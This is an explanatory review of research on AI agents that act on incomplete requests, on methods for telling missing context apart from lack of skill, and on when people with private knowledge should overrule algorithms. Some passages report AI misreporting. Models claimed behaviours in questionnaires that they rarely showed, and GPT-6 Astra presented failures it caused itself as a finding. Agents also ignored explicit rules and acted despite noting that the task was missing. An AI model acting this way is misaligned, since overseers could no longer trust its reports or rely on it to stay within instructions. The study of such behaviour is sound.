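The stakes made little difference to how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have affected a shared system. Vaguer intentions prompted more questions only up to a point. When Claude Haiku 4.5 ran in Claude Code, the rate of questions rose from 30% at the clearest level to 63%, then dropped to 50% at the vaguest. But the rate kept rising as the target became less certain. Ji and colleagues think this is because an unclear target gives the agent an easy question to ask, while danger doesn't indicate which fact is missing. For example, an agent that finds three old branches can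 ask which one the user means.

Both the model and the harness affected how often agents asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs in one harness and 45% in another, while DeepSeek V4 asked in under 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in Codex, its developer's own harness, but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a dry run or a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a tool for it, but they did not test this separately. Two of their three models are small and cheap.

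### Well-sourced answers to a different question

A deep research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions and gave the resulting questions to three such agents. They graded each report against the original question and checked whether the cited documents supported the report's claims.

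On one set of questions, removing all the important details cut average scores by 60% to 65%. On two other sets, scores fell by 26% to 53%. But the citations were about as reliable as before. In one example, the original question was about using the drug tranexamic acid to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, the agent wrote mostly about people coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score halved. A reader who checked the sources would have found little wrong with such a report, because the problem was the choice of subject. The agents also drew their search terms less from the user's question and more from the model's background knowledge, which fits the earlier account of models filling gaps with the usual case.

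Wen and colleagues sorted the responses by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing the missing information. The table shows the results for the questions with the most detail removed, and the range across the three sets.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
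| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

In three of the four kinds of altered question, reports with a stated assumption lost more marks than reports whose agent noticed nothing. This doesn't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse, because agents may have noticed only the larger gaps, which would have hurt the score anyway. The marking also gives no credit for the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that the user can see it and object. A user who reads "I have assumed you mean bleeding from the lungs" knows that the report rests on an assumption that may be wrong.

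### What agents do when a user can reply

Many everyday requests are incomplete even when no experimenter has removed information from them. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 86 such tasks, with a simulated user who knew the relevant facts and could answer questions. For example, when a parent wanted to limit a child's tablet use, a Claude model asked which device it was, while a GPT model gave instructions for several devices without asking, and either response might suit a parent.

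Most of the GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions when they filled in missing information, while Qwen's and Google's models more often left them unstated. A traveller without a car could then book a hotel from an itinerary planned on the unstated assumption that they would drive.

A model's description of its own behaviour is not a reliable guide to what it does. Song and colleagues gave 14 of the models a multiple-choice questionnaire about their typical behaviour. In 91.4% of the answers, the model reported that it asks users questions both before and after its first attempt at a task, but the models did so in 15.9% of the tasks where this applied. In 62.1% of the answers, the model reported that it proceeds with clearly flagged assumptions when information is missing, but the observed rate was 35.5%.

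The behaviour was also difficult to change by instruction. The researchers told two of Google's Gemma models to adopt whichever behaviour they showed least often. The larger model's use of the requested behaviour rose from 16.5% to 98.4% for emoji and other decoration, but only from 1.6% to 11.6% for handling missing information, where the smaller model stayed at 1.6%. This does not show that an instruction to ask for missing information would fail, because the rarest behaviour may not have been asking, and the test covered only two small models from one family.

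### Facts that nobody wrote down

These experiments delete written text, whereas much political and personal context was never written down. The difference may not affect an agent's first guess, because an agent reads only its input and, if the rest of that input is the same, can't tell whether a sentence was deleted or never existed. The common finding that agents often proceed when a request looks complete should therefore apply to unwritten facts too.

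However, the rest of the input in these experiments seldom matches what an agent would have in a real firm. Huang and colleagues checked tool names, descriptions and error messages to make sure that none revealed the missing information. In a real firm, old emails and half-finished documents may contain hints. Ji and colleagues point out that a real operator would use knowledge of the organisation to work out which target a colleague meant, but their test environments contain no such knowledge. An agent with access to a firm's files might therefore make fewer mistakes, though it might also make new ones, as the agent at Google did when it tagged a vice-president in bugs.

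Wen and colleagues did the most to check that the gaps they created in questions were realistic. They had three junior researchers use a deep research agent for two weeks and reword their questions until the answers satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first, usually about its scope, its technical terms or the kind of answer wanted. Wen and colleagues then automatically removed such details from the final questions and asked GPT-4o to distinguish the results from the researchers' real first attempts. It was right 58% of the time in one test and 54% in another, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

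That is good evidence that the gaps look natural, at least to an older model. But the researchers noticed all of these gaps and could fill them themselves once they had seen a disappointing answer. If a researcher never realised that a detail mattered, it would be missing from the final question as well.

The same limit applies to the simulated users who answer questions. They can see the deleted text, so they resemble the head of compliance, who remembers the promise, and not the head of support, who would not think to mention repeat complaints. The recovery in *LHAW* is therefore probably better than an agent could expect from people who don't know which fact it needs.

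The tests also rarely cover organisational knowledge. *LHAW* has a category for missing business rules, jargon and background, but none of its 85 tasks from the simulated firm is in that category. Experiments that remove information also cannot cover priorities that nobody has settled, such as what a firm meant when it promised "better service", because there is no original instruction to delete or to mark the agent against.

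## Telling missing context from lack of skill

When an agent puts the wrong metric on a dashboard, the mistake looks the same whether the agent lacked skill or context. The firm needs to know which it was, because a better model or harness can correct an error of skill but can't supply missing context, such as a promise that nobody wrote down.

### Adding the suspected fact

The most direct test is to add the fact to the agent's input and run the task again. At a firm that made the promise, someone adds "We promised the regulator fewer repeat complaints" to the request and changes nothing else. If the agent now picks repeat complaints, it had the skill to choose correctly but lacked the fact. If it still picks reply time, it may not understand why such a promise matters for a dashboard, or it may lack a second fact, such as that the regulator will read this dashboard.

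Each version of the task, with and without the sentence, needs several runs, because an agent that picks repeat complaints on 30% of its runs regardless of what it reads will sometimes switch by chance. The sentence might also change the agent's choice just by mentioning complaints. To rule that out, the tester can try a sentence that mentions complaints but has no bearing on the choice, such as "The log of repeat complaints is in a separate folder." *Dude, Where's My State?* used irrelevant values for the same purpose.

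Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, ran this kind of test on customer-service agents, but with the user rather than the agent lacking the fact. In one conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. The shop's system could only cancel whole orders, but the agent didn't mention this, and the customer confirmed the cancellation. In another run, the agent explained the limit, and the customer kept the order. The researchers took failed conversations and added the information the user needed to the agent's last message before it first changed anything. This corrected the agent's next change more often than adding extra words or the agent's private reasoning did, so the length of the message doesn't explain the improvement.

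An agent that succeeds after a fact is added may have already read that fact and ignored it. *ACCORD* examined failed runs and found that the agent had already seen the information it needed in 20 of 30 household tasks and 10 of 30 app tasks. *ACCORD* therefore pauses the agent before each action that changes something, while a second agent repeats relevant facts from earlier steps and looks up others. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the completion rate on the harder app tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%, although the first agent already had all the added information or could have looked it up.

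Anyone who runs the test should therefore also search the input for the fact. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) applies a similar rule by analyzing only failures where the agent could have discovered the information through documented actions. For example, some agents changed the settings on a phone without checking which device was playing the music.

The main weakness of the test is that someone must already suspect the fact and know whether it is true. If the sentence appeared in a request at a firm that made no promise, the agent there would also switch to repeat complaints. The test also cannot help if the firm has never settled what it promised.

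Before deployment, a firm can run the request once with each possible version of a missing fact. If the answers differ, somebody should find out which version is true before the agent acts. This works even if nobody recorded the fact, as long as somebody thinks of it.

### Swapping experts' judgments

A firm can sometimes detect that a fact is missing, without knowing what it is, if people who knew the fact have made many similar decisions. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test of whether experts can tell apart cases that look the same to an algorithm.

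Comparing the experts' accuracy with the algorithm's would not be enough. An expert may know a decisive fact but weigh everything else badly, and so make more errors than an algorithm that lacks the fact.

For each past case, the test needs the data available to the algorithm, the expert's judgment and the eventual outcome. It has four steps.

1. Pair up cases whose data are identical, or as similar as possible.
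2. Count the experts' errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap its two expert judgments if the coin lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and work out how often the shuffled judgments have fewer errors than the real ones, counting each tie as half.

If the experts used only the data, swapping their judgments between two cases with identical data makes no difference to accuracy on average. If the real judgments are more accurate than nearly all the shuffled versions, the experts probably used information missing from the data.

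Suppose a researcher collects dashboards from pairs of firms with identical documents, where each manager knew their own firm's history. Swapping the dashboards within a pair changes the number of errors only if the two managers chose different metrics and the right metrics also differed. Suppose six pairs meet both conditions. In five of them both managers chose correctly, and in the sixth both chose wrongly, which makes two errors in total.

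Six coin tosses have 64 equally likely results. Only one of these, swapping the sixth pair alone, gives fewer than two errors. Six others give exactly two errors, either by swapping nothing or by swapping the sixth pair and one other. If we count each of those six as half, the share is (1 + 6/2)/64 = 6.25%, so managers with no extra knowledge would do this well about one time in 16. With ten correct pairs and two wrong ones, the share falls to about 1%.

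Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. The data were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, and included blood pressure and pulse. The expert judgment was the doctor's decision to admit the patient or send them home. Admission counted as the correct decision if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was first sent home and then readmitted within 30 days.

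The doctors were less accurate than the score. Their decisions were right in 55% of cases, while admitting everyone with a score above 1, in line with medical guidelines, would have been right in 60%. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it. But the swaps showed that the doctors knew something the score did not include.

| Pairs of patients | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors | Share of shuffles that beat the doctors |
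|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | under 0.1% |

The 100 pairs have the same five-to-one split as the managers, and 1,000 random shuffles gave almost the same percentage as the hand calculation. The patients in each pair were identical on all nine inputs, so no algorithm that uses only those inputs could have told them apart. The doctors may have asked about blood thinners, for example, which make bleeding worse but are not part of the score.

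This result shows that information was missing from the nine inputs, but it doesn't establish that the hospital's files lacked it too. An agent with access to the patients' full records might have found some of what the doctors knew.

The test also assumes that the expert's judgment does not affect the outcome. Admitted patients have more opportunity to receive an urgent procedure, which could make the doctors look better informed than they were. In these hospitals, a separate specialist usually decided on the procedure, which reduces the problem. The problem would be more serious for the dashboard, because a firm that starts tracking repeat complaints may come to see them as the right metric.

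This method can work even when nobody recorded the missing fact, because the fact influenced the experts' judgments. It can't detect a fact that the experts didn't know or didn't use, and it doesn't reveal which fact was missing. It also needs many cases that look alike. Two patients can easily match on nine inputs, but an agent that reads a firm's emails and documents will almost never see the same input twice.

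### Cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on the same hospital data, found that 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups with identical values for all nine inputs. Most groups contained only a handful of people. The data are enough to show that doctors add information on average, but the groups are too small to show for which patients.

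The follow-up therefore uses larger groups. It calls a group indistinguishable to a family of algorithms if no algorithm in the family can predict much about who in the group will have the bad outcome. Formally, for every algorithm f in the family,

|Cov(f(x), y)| ≤ α within the group,

where f(x) is the algorithm's prediction from the input x, y is the outcome and α is a small number. If the experts' judgments still correlate with the outcome within such a group, they add something that the whole family of algorithms lacks.

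For the hospital, the family was all decision trees that ask at most three questions in a row about a patient's nine inputs and risk score. This reduced the 669 groups to seven. In some of the seven, the doctors' decisions still helped to predict the outcomes of patients whom the researchers had held back for testing. (Whether such knowledge improves decisions in practice is a separate question.)

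Larger groups make the test practical, but they also make it harder to tell missing context from lack of skill. A doctor can distinguish two patients with identical data only by using other facts. But if the patients merely look alike to a simple algorithm, a better algorithm might distinguish them using the same data.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, report a case of this. They compared three radiologists with eight algorithms on 500 chest X-rays. For 148 of the patients, all eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung. The radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in this group whose lungs had not collapsed, although they also missed between 7% and 27% of the real cases. But the radiologists had seen only the X-rays, just like the algorithms. Their advantage came from reading the images differently, and anyone who took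 it as evidence of a missing fact would have been wrong. (It may not all have been skill either, since the "correct" diagnosis was the majority opinion of five other radiologists.)

### Corrupting the task description

An agent may also fail because it attends too little to what it has been given. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested this by stopping agents partway through a task and replacing the task description with "xxxx". The agents could still see their earlier actions, the current situation and the available actions, and their instructions allowed them to ask for clarification. The table shows how often they acted anyway.

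| Model | Household tasks | Science experiments | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

Agents usually acted more often when the situation suggested an obvious next step. In household tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when there was such a step and in 28.9% when it still had to make a choice. In some responses, agents acknowledged that the task was missing and then acted anyway.

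Carrying on is sometimes reasonable. Liu and colleagues removed explicit statements of the goal, but an agent that has already picked a shirt's size and colour can still guess that somebody wants the shirt. They also ran a stricter test, in which they swapped the task for one where the obvious next step was wrong. One model correctly restated its new task, which was to put two phones in a safe, and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Missing context can't explain that error. As the researchers trained models on recorded runs, the models generally became more likely to repeat actions that didn't suit the new task.

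For the support dashboard, a tester could replace the request with "xxxx" or a request for a sales dashboard. If the agent still produces a chart of reply times, it is probably copying a pattern in the files, and telling it about the promise may not help. The test doesn't require experts, outcomes or a suspicion about a particular fact. But it only removes information from the input, so it can't detect a fact that nobody recorded.

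### Checking whether the information is sufficient

Other methods judge whether the available information is enough to support an answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2024) did this for systems that retrieve documents and then answer questions from them. They call the documents sufficient if the documents support a plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

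Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether the documents were sufficient to answer each question, without seeing the correct answer. It agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. Developers can use such labels to sort a system's errors. A wrong answer suggests a lack of skill if the documents were sufficient, and missing information if they were not.

The now-old models that Joren and colleagues tested made both kinds of error. They also answered between 35% and 62% of questions correctly when the documents were insufficient, mostly because they had learned the answer in training, but sometimes because they guessed correctly between two options. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the agent had the information it needed.

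*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses human annotators' lists of the evidence needed to check each claim, rather than the model's own judgment, to determine whether the evidence is sufficient. If the system has retrieved a complete set of that evidence, any remaining error must come from a later step. The paper also separates two causes of an "insufficient evidence" verdict: the model may have abstained, or a rule in the surrounding software may have overridden its verdict. In an agent, such a rule would be part of the harness, so a better model would not remove the problem.

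Neither approach is reliable when nobody recorded the fact. If a firm's files are full of reply-time targets, they support a plausible answer to the dashboard request, so a rater could call them sufficient. Joren and colleagues' definition deliberately counts documents as sufficient even if the answer they support is wrong, because a rater that doesn't know the right answer can't check it.

Agents sometimes report that information is missing. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks whether such reports are true. The paper's tool, AgentScope, uses a model to search the earlier steps of a failed run for the information. It classifies the failure as "insufficient context" if the information is absent and as a "context miss" if it is there.

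An agent that is confidently wrong doesn't report missing information, so its error never triggers the check for insufficient context. AgentScope may give the error the opposite label, "context miss", because that label also covers definite conclusions that nothing in the earlier steps supports. The label could then wrongly imply that the agent overlooked a promise that was never in its input.

The tool is also often wrong about the type of failure. Bi and colleagues planted ten types of error in 303 runs, and AgentScope identified the right type in 42% to 46% of the runs, depending on the model it used and whether it saw the task's solution. A single model reading the whole run was right less than half as often, in 18% to 21% of the runs.

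An agent that doesn't mention a gap may still have noticed it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes models that recognise that a question lacks information but answer anyway. Its remedy is to make the model judge whether it can answer the question before trying to solve it, and stop if it can't. Asking for this judgment separately would also show whether an agent missed the gap or noticed it and guessed. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) offers a way to test this judgment, using pairs of puzzles that differ by a single example. The puzzle can't be solved without that example, so the model should decline to answer when it is missing.

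### Separating doubt about the question from doubt about the answer

If an agent gives different answers on different runs, the question may be unclear, or the agent may not know how to answer it. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by having a model write possible clarifications. One clarification of "Who is the president of this country?" is that the country is the United States. The model then answers each clarified question several times. If its answers are stable for each clarification but differ between clarifications, the original question is unclear. If its answers to the same clarified question still vary, the model probably doesn't know the answer.

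In symbols, with Y for the answer and C for the clarification,

H(Y) = I(Y; C) + average over C of H(Y | C).

H is entropy, a measure of how much the answers vary. In bits, it is 0 if the answer is always the same and 1 if there are two equally common answers. I(Y; C), the mutual information, is the part of that variation that the clarifications explain. Hou and colleagues treat this part as doubt about the question and the remaining variation, averaged over the clarifications, as doubt about the answer.

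Suppose the clarification for the dashboard could be either that the firm made the promise (30% likely) or that it did not (70% likely). A skilled agent picks the right metric in each case, while an unskilled one ignores the clarification and picks repeat complaints 30% of the time.

| | Skilled agent | Unskilled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Picks repeat complaints if told of the promise | 100% | 30% |
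| Picks repeat complaints if told there was none | 0% | 30% |
| Total doubt | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Doubt about the question | 0.88 bits | 0 |
| Doubt about the answer | 0 | 0.88 bits |

The total is the same for both, so measuring only how much the answers vary would not distinguish them. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model's answers can also vary because of randomness in how it generates text. Some of what looks like ignorance in the last row may be due to this randomness.

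This method works like the add-the-fact test, except that nobody needs to know whether the fact is true. It requires no experts, outcomes or records, so it can work even when nobody wrote the fact down. But the model has to generate the right clarification. Hou and colleagues measured how well their method distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect performance scores 100. It scored 71.7 with clarifications written by GPT-4 and 89.8 with the correct ones from the test data, while rival methods scored about 55.

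Newer models would probably suggest better clarifications, and one might well think of a promise to a regulator. It would also have to judge how likely the promise was. If the skilled agent gave the promise a probability of 1%, its uncertainty about the question would be only 0.08 bits, and it would probably go ahead without asking.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the distinction matters in practice because an agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request, but look up a fact it doesn't know or leave the decision to someone else. This is harder to apply to the dashboard, because the agent's uncertainty about the question is 0.88 bits whether the promise is in a letter it hasn't opened or only in the memory of the head of compliance. The agent should therefore search the letters before it interrupts anyone.

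## How much people with context add

An agent that finds nothing in the letters can still ask somebody at the firm. How much that helps depends on whether people who know a place make better decisions because of what they know. In software, insiders have a large advantage over outsiders, though it isn't clear how much of that advantage an agent would lack. In medicine and the courts, people who overrule a formula because they think they know better are often wrong.

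### Maintainers and contractors

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* is a 2025 paper from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. For the paper, METR compared how long its code's maintainers and outside contractors took to resolve five issues (reported faults or requested changes) in that code. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster.

Five issues from one organisation can't establish a typical ratio. The maintainers may also have been better programmers, or have already had a fix in mind. Still, METR generally hires experienced professionals for such work, so skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

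However, the comparison measured time. If a contractor can find the relevant facts by reading the code for long enough, those facts are in the input, and the delay is time spent searching. An agent reads much faster than a contractor, so it might recover this kind of context quickly.

The result affects how to interpret METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes to complete tasks on which the agent has a predicted 50% chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this expert is like a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no prior context. If maintainers were always 5 to 18 times faster, a task that takes such a person eight hours would take a maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced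 insider's work.

The tasks are also self-contained and well specified, to make them fair to both agents and people. This is sensible for measuring skill, but a rising time horizon therefore shows little about tasks with missing context. In a note from January 2026, one of the paper's main authors at METR lists the lack of prior context as one way the tasks differ from real work. The tasks also don't involve a continuing exchange with a person. The author therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone, or only with the feedback a manager would give a human employee.

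### Patches that pass the tests

A maintainer's knowledge may also affect what counts as a good solution. In March 2026, METR published a study of this using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real issues in open-source projects and automated tests grade the result. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into the project and explained any rejections.

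Reviewers can be inconsistent, so the maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without knowing which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, and METR used this figure as the baseline. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Averaged over the models, the adjusted score was 24 percentage points lower than the score from the automated tests.

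Missing context can explain only some of that gap. The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the issue or for breaking other code. Those are mostly errors of skill, which a careful person without context could find by reading and running the program. They rejected others for poor code quality, which covers both long-winded code and code that ignores the project's standards. Unwritten standards could be missing context, but an agent can often infer them from the surrounding code.

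Comparing the models also suggests that skill matters. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality. The newer model had no private information about the projects, so this part of the gap must have been one that a better model could close.

The agents also had only one attempt. A human developer usually submits a patch, reads the maintainers' comments and revises it. The 47 human patches had probably already benefited from such comments. Developers learn things from these comments that may not be in the project's files, such as "we don't add settings for this". METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the problems.

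The maintainers rejected about 15 of the 47 human patches, although their own projects had merged all of them. On average, they rated the human patches 90% of the way to acceptable, so the disagreements were probably about finishing touches. The age of the issues and the lack of the usual automated checks may also have contributed to the rejections. But if two insiders can disagree about a patch, an agent can't always learn the right answer by asking one of them.

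These results are already dated, since the newest model in the review was Claude 4.5 Sonnet from September 2025. The gap between the tests and the maintainers' decisions seemed to widen by 9.6 percentage points a year, but METR considers this weak evidence. For only the models that led the field at release, the estimate was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap may instead have been shrinking.

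### Doing Epoch AI's work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested much newer models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) describes a test in which six models attempted tasks that Epoch's staff do. People graded the results by the standard they apply to employees, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

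Most of the failures that the group describes look like lack of skill, which suggests that the remaining gap is not mainly due to what employees know about Epoch, such as what its readers want or which ideas it has already rejected. According to Hong, the models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

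An earlier round of the test gives clearer examples. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An outsider who looked at the settings could have spotted the mistake. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had received many examples of Epoch's graphics that showed the house style.

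The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment or learning a pattern from examples. Weak judgment could explain the difference, but so could missing context, because open-ended tasks depend more on local preferences.

The best models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%. A few weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%. A new model could not have supplied facts that only Epoch's staff knew, so the rise suggests that much of the earlier gap came from a lack of skill, though the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

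Two Claude models analysed a data centre to a contractor's standard, but not to an employee's. Employees may do better because they have more context, or because they have more practice. Epoch could test whether context matters by giving a model a briefing from the employee who normally does the task and seeing whether its score rises.

Another recent test supports the view that agents still do much less than they could with the information they are given. In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, agents work on long projects using thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the leading model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models often missed whole files, while stronger ones met the obvious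 requirements but missed details that they could have found only by combining several sources. An employee who attended the meetings might remember such details and avoid the search that agents do badly.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that finished hours before the deadline with more than half of their budget unspent, although they could monitor their spending and their instructions encouraged them to use the money. When they reviewed their own work, they noticed many of the problems that experts later found, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. They also ignored explicit rules. A person with inside knowledge might have done better, but these agents were not yet using what they had been told.

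### The broken leg

The argument about whether people with extra knowledge should overrule a formula began in psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl imagined a formula that uses facts such as age, academic field and introversion to predict whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. It gives a probability of 90%. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, because the professor will almost certainly stay home and broken legs are too rare for the formula to include.

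The promise to the regulator is a broken leg for the support dashboard.

Meehl did not think such cases justified trusting experts in general. The same book reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, and the rules did as well or better in nearly all of them. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) suggested that this was partly because experts see too many exceptions. When experts can overrule a formula freely, their mistaken corrections outnumber the good ones.

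Suppose managers can overrule an AI agent's choice of reply time if they remember their firm making a promise about repeat complaints. When the firm did make one, they remember it 90% of the time. But some managers at firms that made no promise also think they remember one, perhaps because they are thinking of something said at another firm.

| Firms with a promise | False memories at other firms | Overrides that are right | Accuracy with overrides | Accuracy of always choosing reply time |
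|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 66% | 83% | 70% |
| 30% | 50% | 44% | 62% | 70% |
| 1% | 20% | 4% | 80% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 65% | 99.4% | 99% |

In the first row, managers correctly overrule the agent in 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of firms and wrongly overrule it in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%, so overrides raise accuracy by 13 percentage points. In the third row, managers with equally reliable memories greatly reduce accuracy, because promises are rare and nearly all the remembered ones are false. When there are two possible answers and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides help only if they are right more than half the time. The rarer exceptions are, the more certain a person has to be that a case is an exception before overruling the agent.

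A report that a professor has a broken leg is a good reason to predict that the professor won't go to see a film, because people seldom imagine a broken leg. A feeling that the professor "isn't in the mood for a film" is much more common and much less reliable.

Later research supports Meehl's caution. Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Statistical rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, where one might expect them to learn what the rules lacked.

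### Radiologists with the patient's history

Having private information doesn't always improve people's decisions. In Alur and colleagues' swapping test, for example, emergency doctors were less accurate than the risk score despite their private information. Researchers can test how extra information affects experts' judgments by giving it to some experts and withholding it from others.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked about 180 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past cases. The radiologists made some assessments with an AI system's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI system had used.

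The history improved the radiologists' assessments. The AI predictions did not improve them on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions. They also treated each prediction as independent of what they could see, although both came from the same X-ray.

The experiment is good evidence that context helps when an expert knows how to use it. A shadow on an X-ray may mean something different in a patient with a fever, which is a definite fact with a known connection to the diagnosis. But the assessments were judged against the opinions of other specialists, so the improvement was in agreement with them. The advantage also came from having the patient's written history, and an AI system that could read it would have had the same facts.

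### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A computer model shows them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. For a time, a technical fault made it show wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the staff's decisions.

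The staff had started to take the scores into account, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. If they had trusted the scores completely, the errors would have carried over into their decisions.

The staff had two advantages over the model. They had heard the caller's account, which the score did not use, and they could look up the family's past contact with the county. Those records aren't private knowledge as this report uses the term, because the faulty model was supposed to use them too. The study can't fully separate the effects of the two advantages. It also defines a wrong score by comparison with the corrected one, so it shows that people noticed a malfunction, but not that they could outperform a working model.

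Later studies of child welfare offer fairly encouraging evidence about what staff add. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) returned to Allegheny County and estimated that following the model alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. Interviews suggested that staff were considering the details of the allegation as well as the family's record, though the smaller gap does not by itself show that their decisions were more accurate.

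*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which some child-welfare teams saw a risk score. Injuries that needed hospital care fell by about 30% among children whose cases went to those teams, although the teams did not simply follow the scores. One explanation is that the score covered the family's history, which left the teams more time to discuss what was new in the report. If so, the people added most when they focused on facts the model lacked.

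### Judges who overrule an algorithm

The strongest evidence against trusting people to override an algorithm comes from bail hearings. Judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, often after seeing an algorithm's recommendation, and they can also hear the defendant and the lawyers. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges who depart from the recommendation do better than the algorithm would have.

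This is hard to measure because nobody can see whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. Cases went to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar groups of defendants. Angelova and colleagues could therefore use what happened when lenient judges released people to learn about those whom strict judges detained.

In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Some evidence suggested that they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, while the others overreacted to striking events. A defendant's violent past, for example, is easy to notice, but the algorithm has usually already taken it into account.

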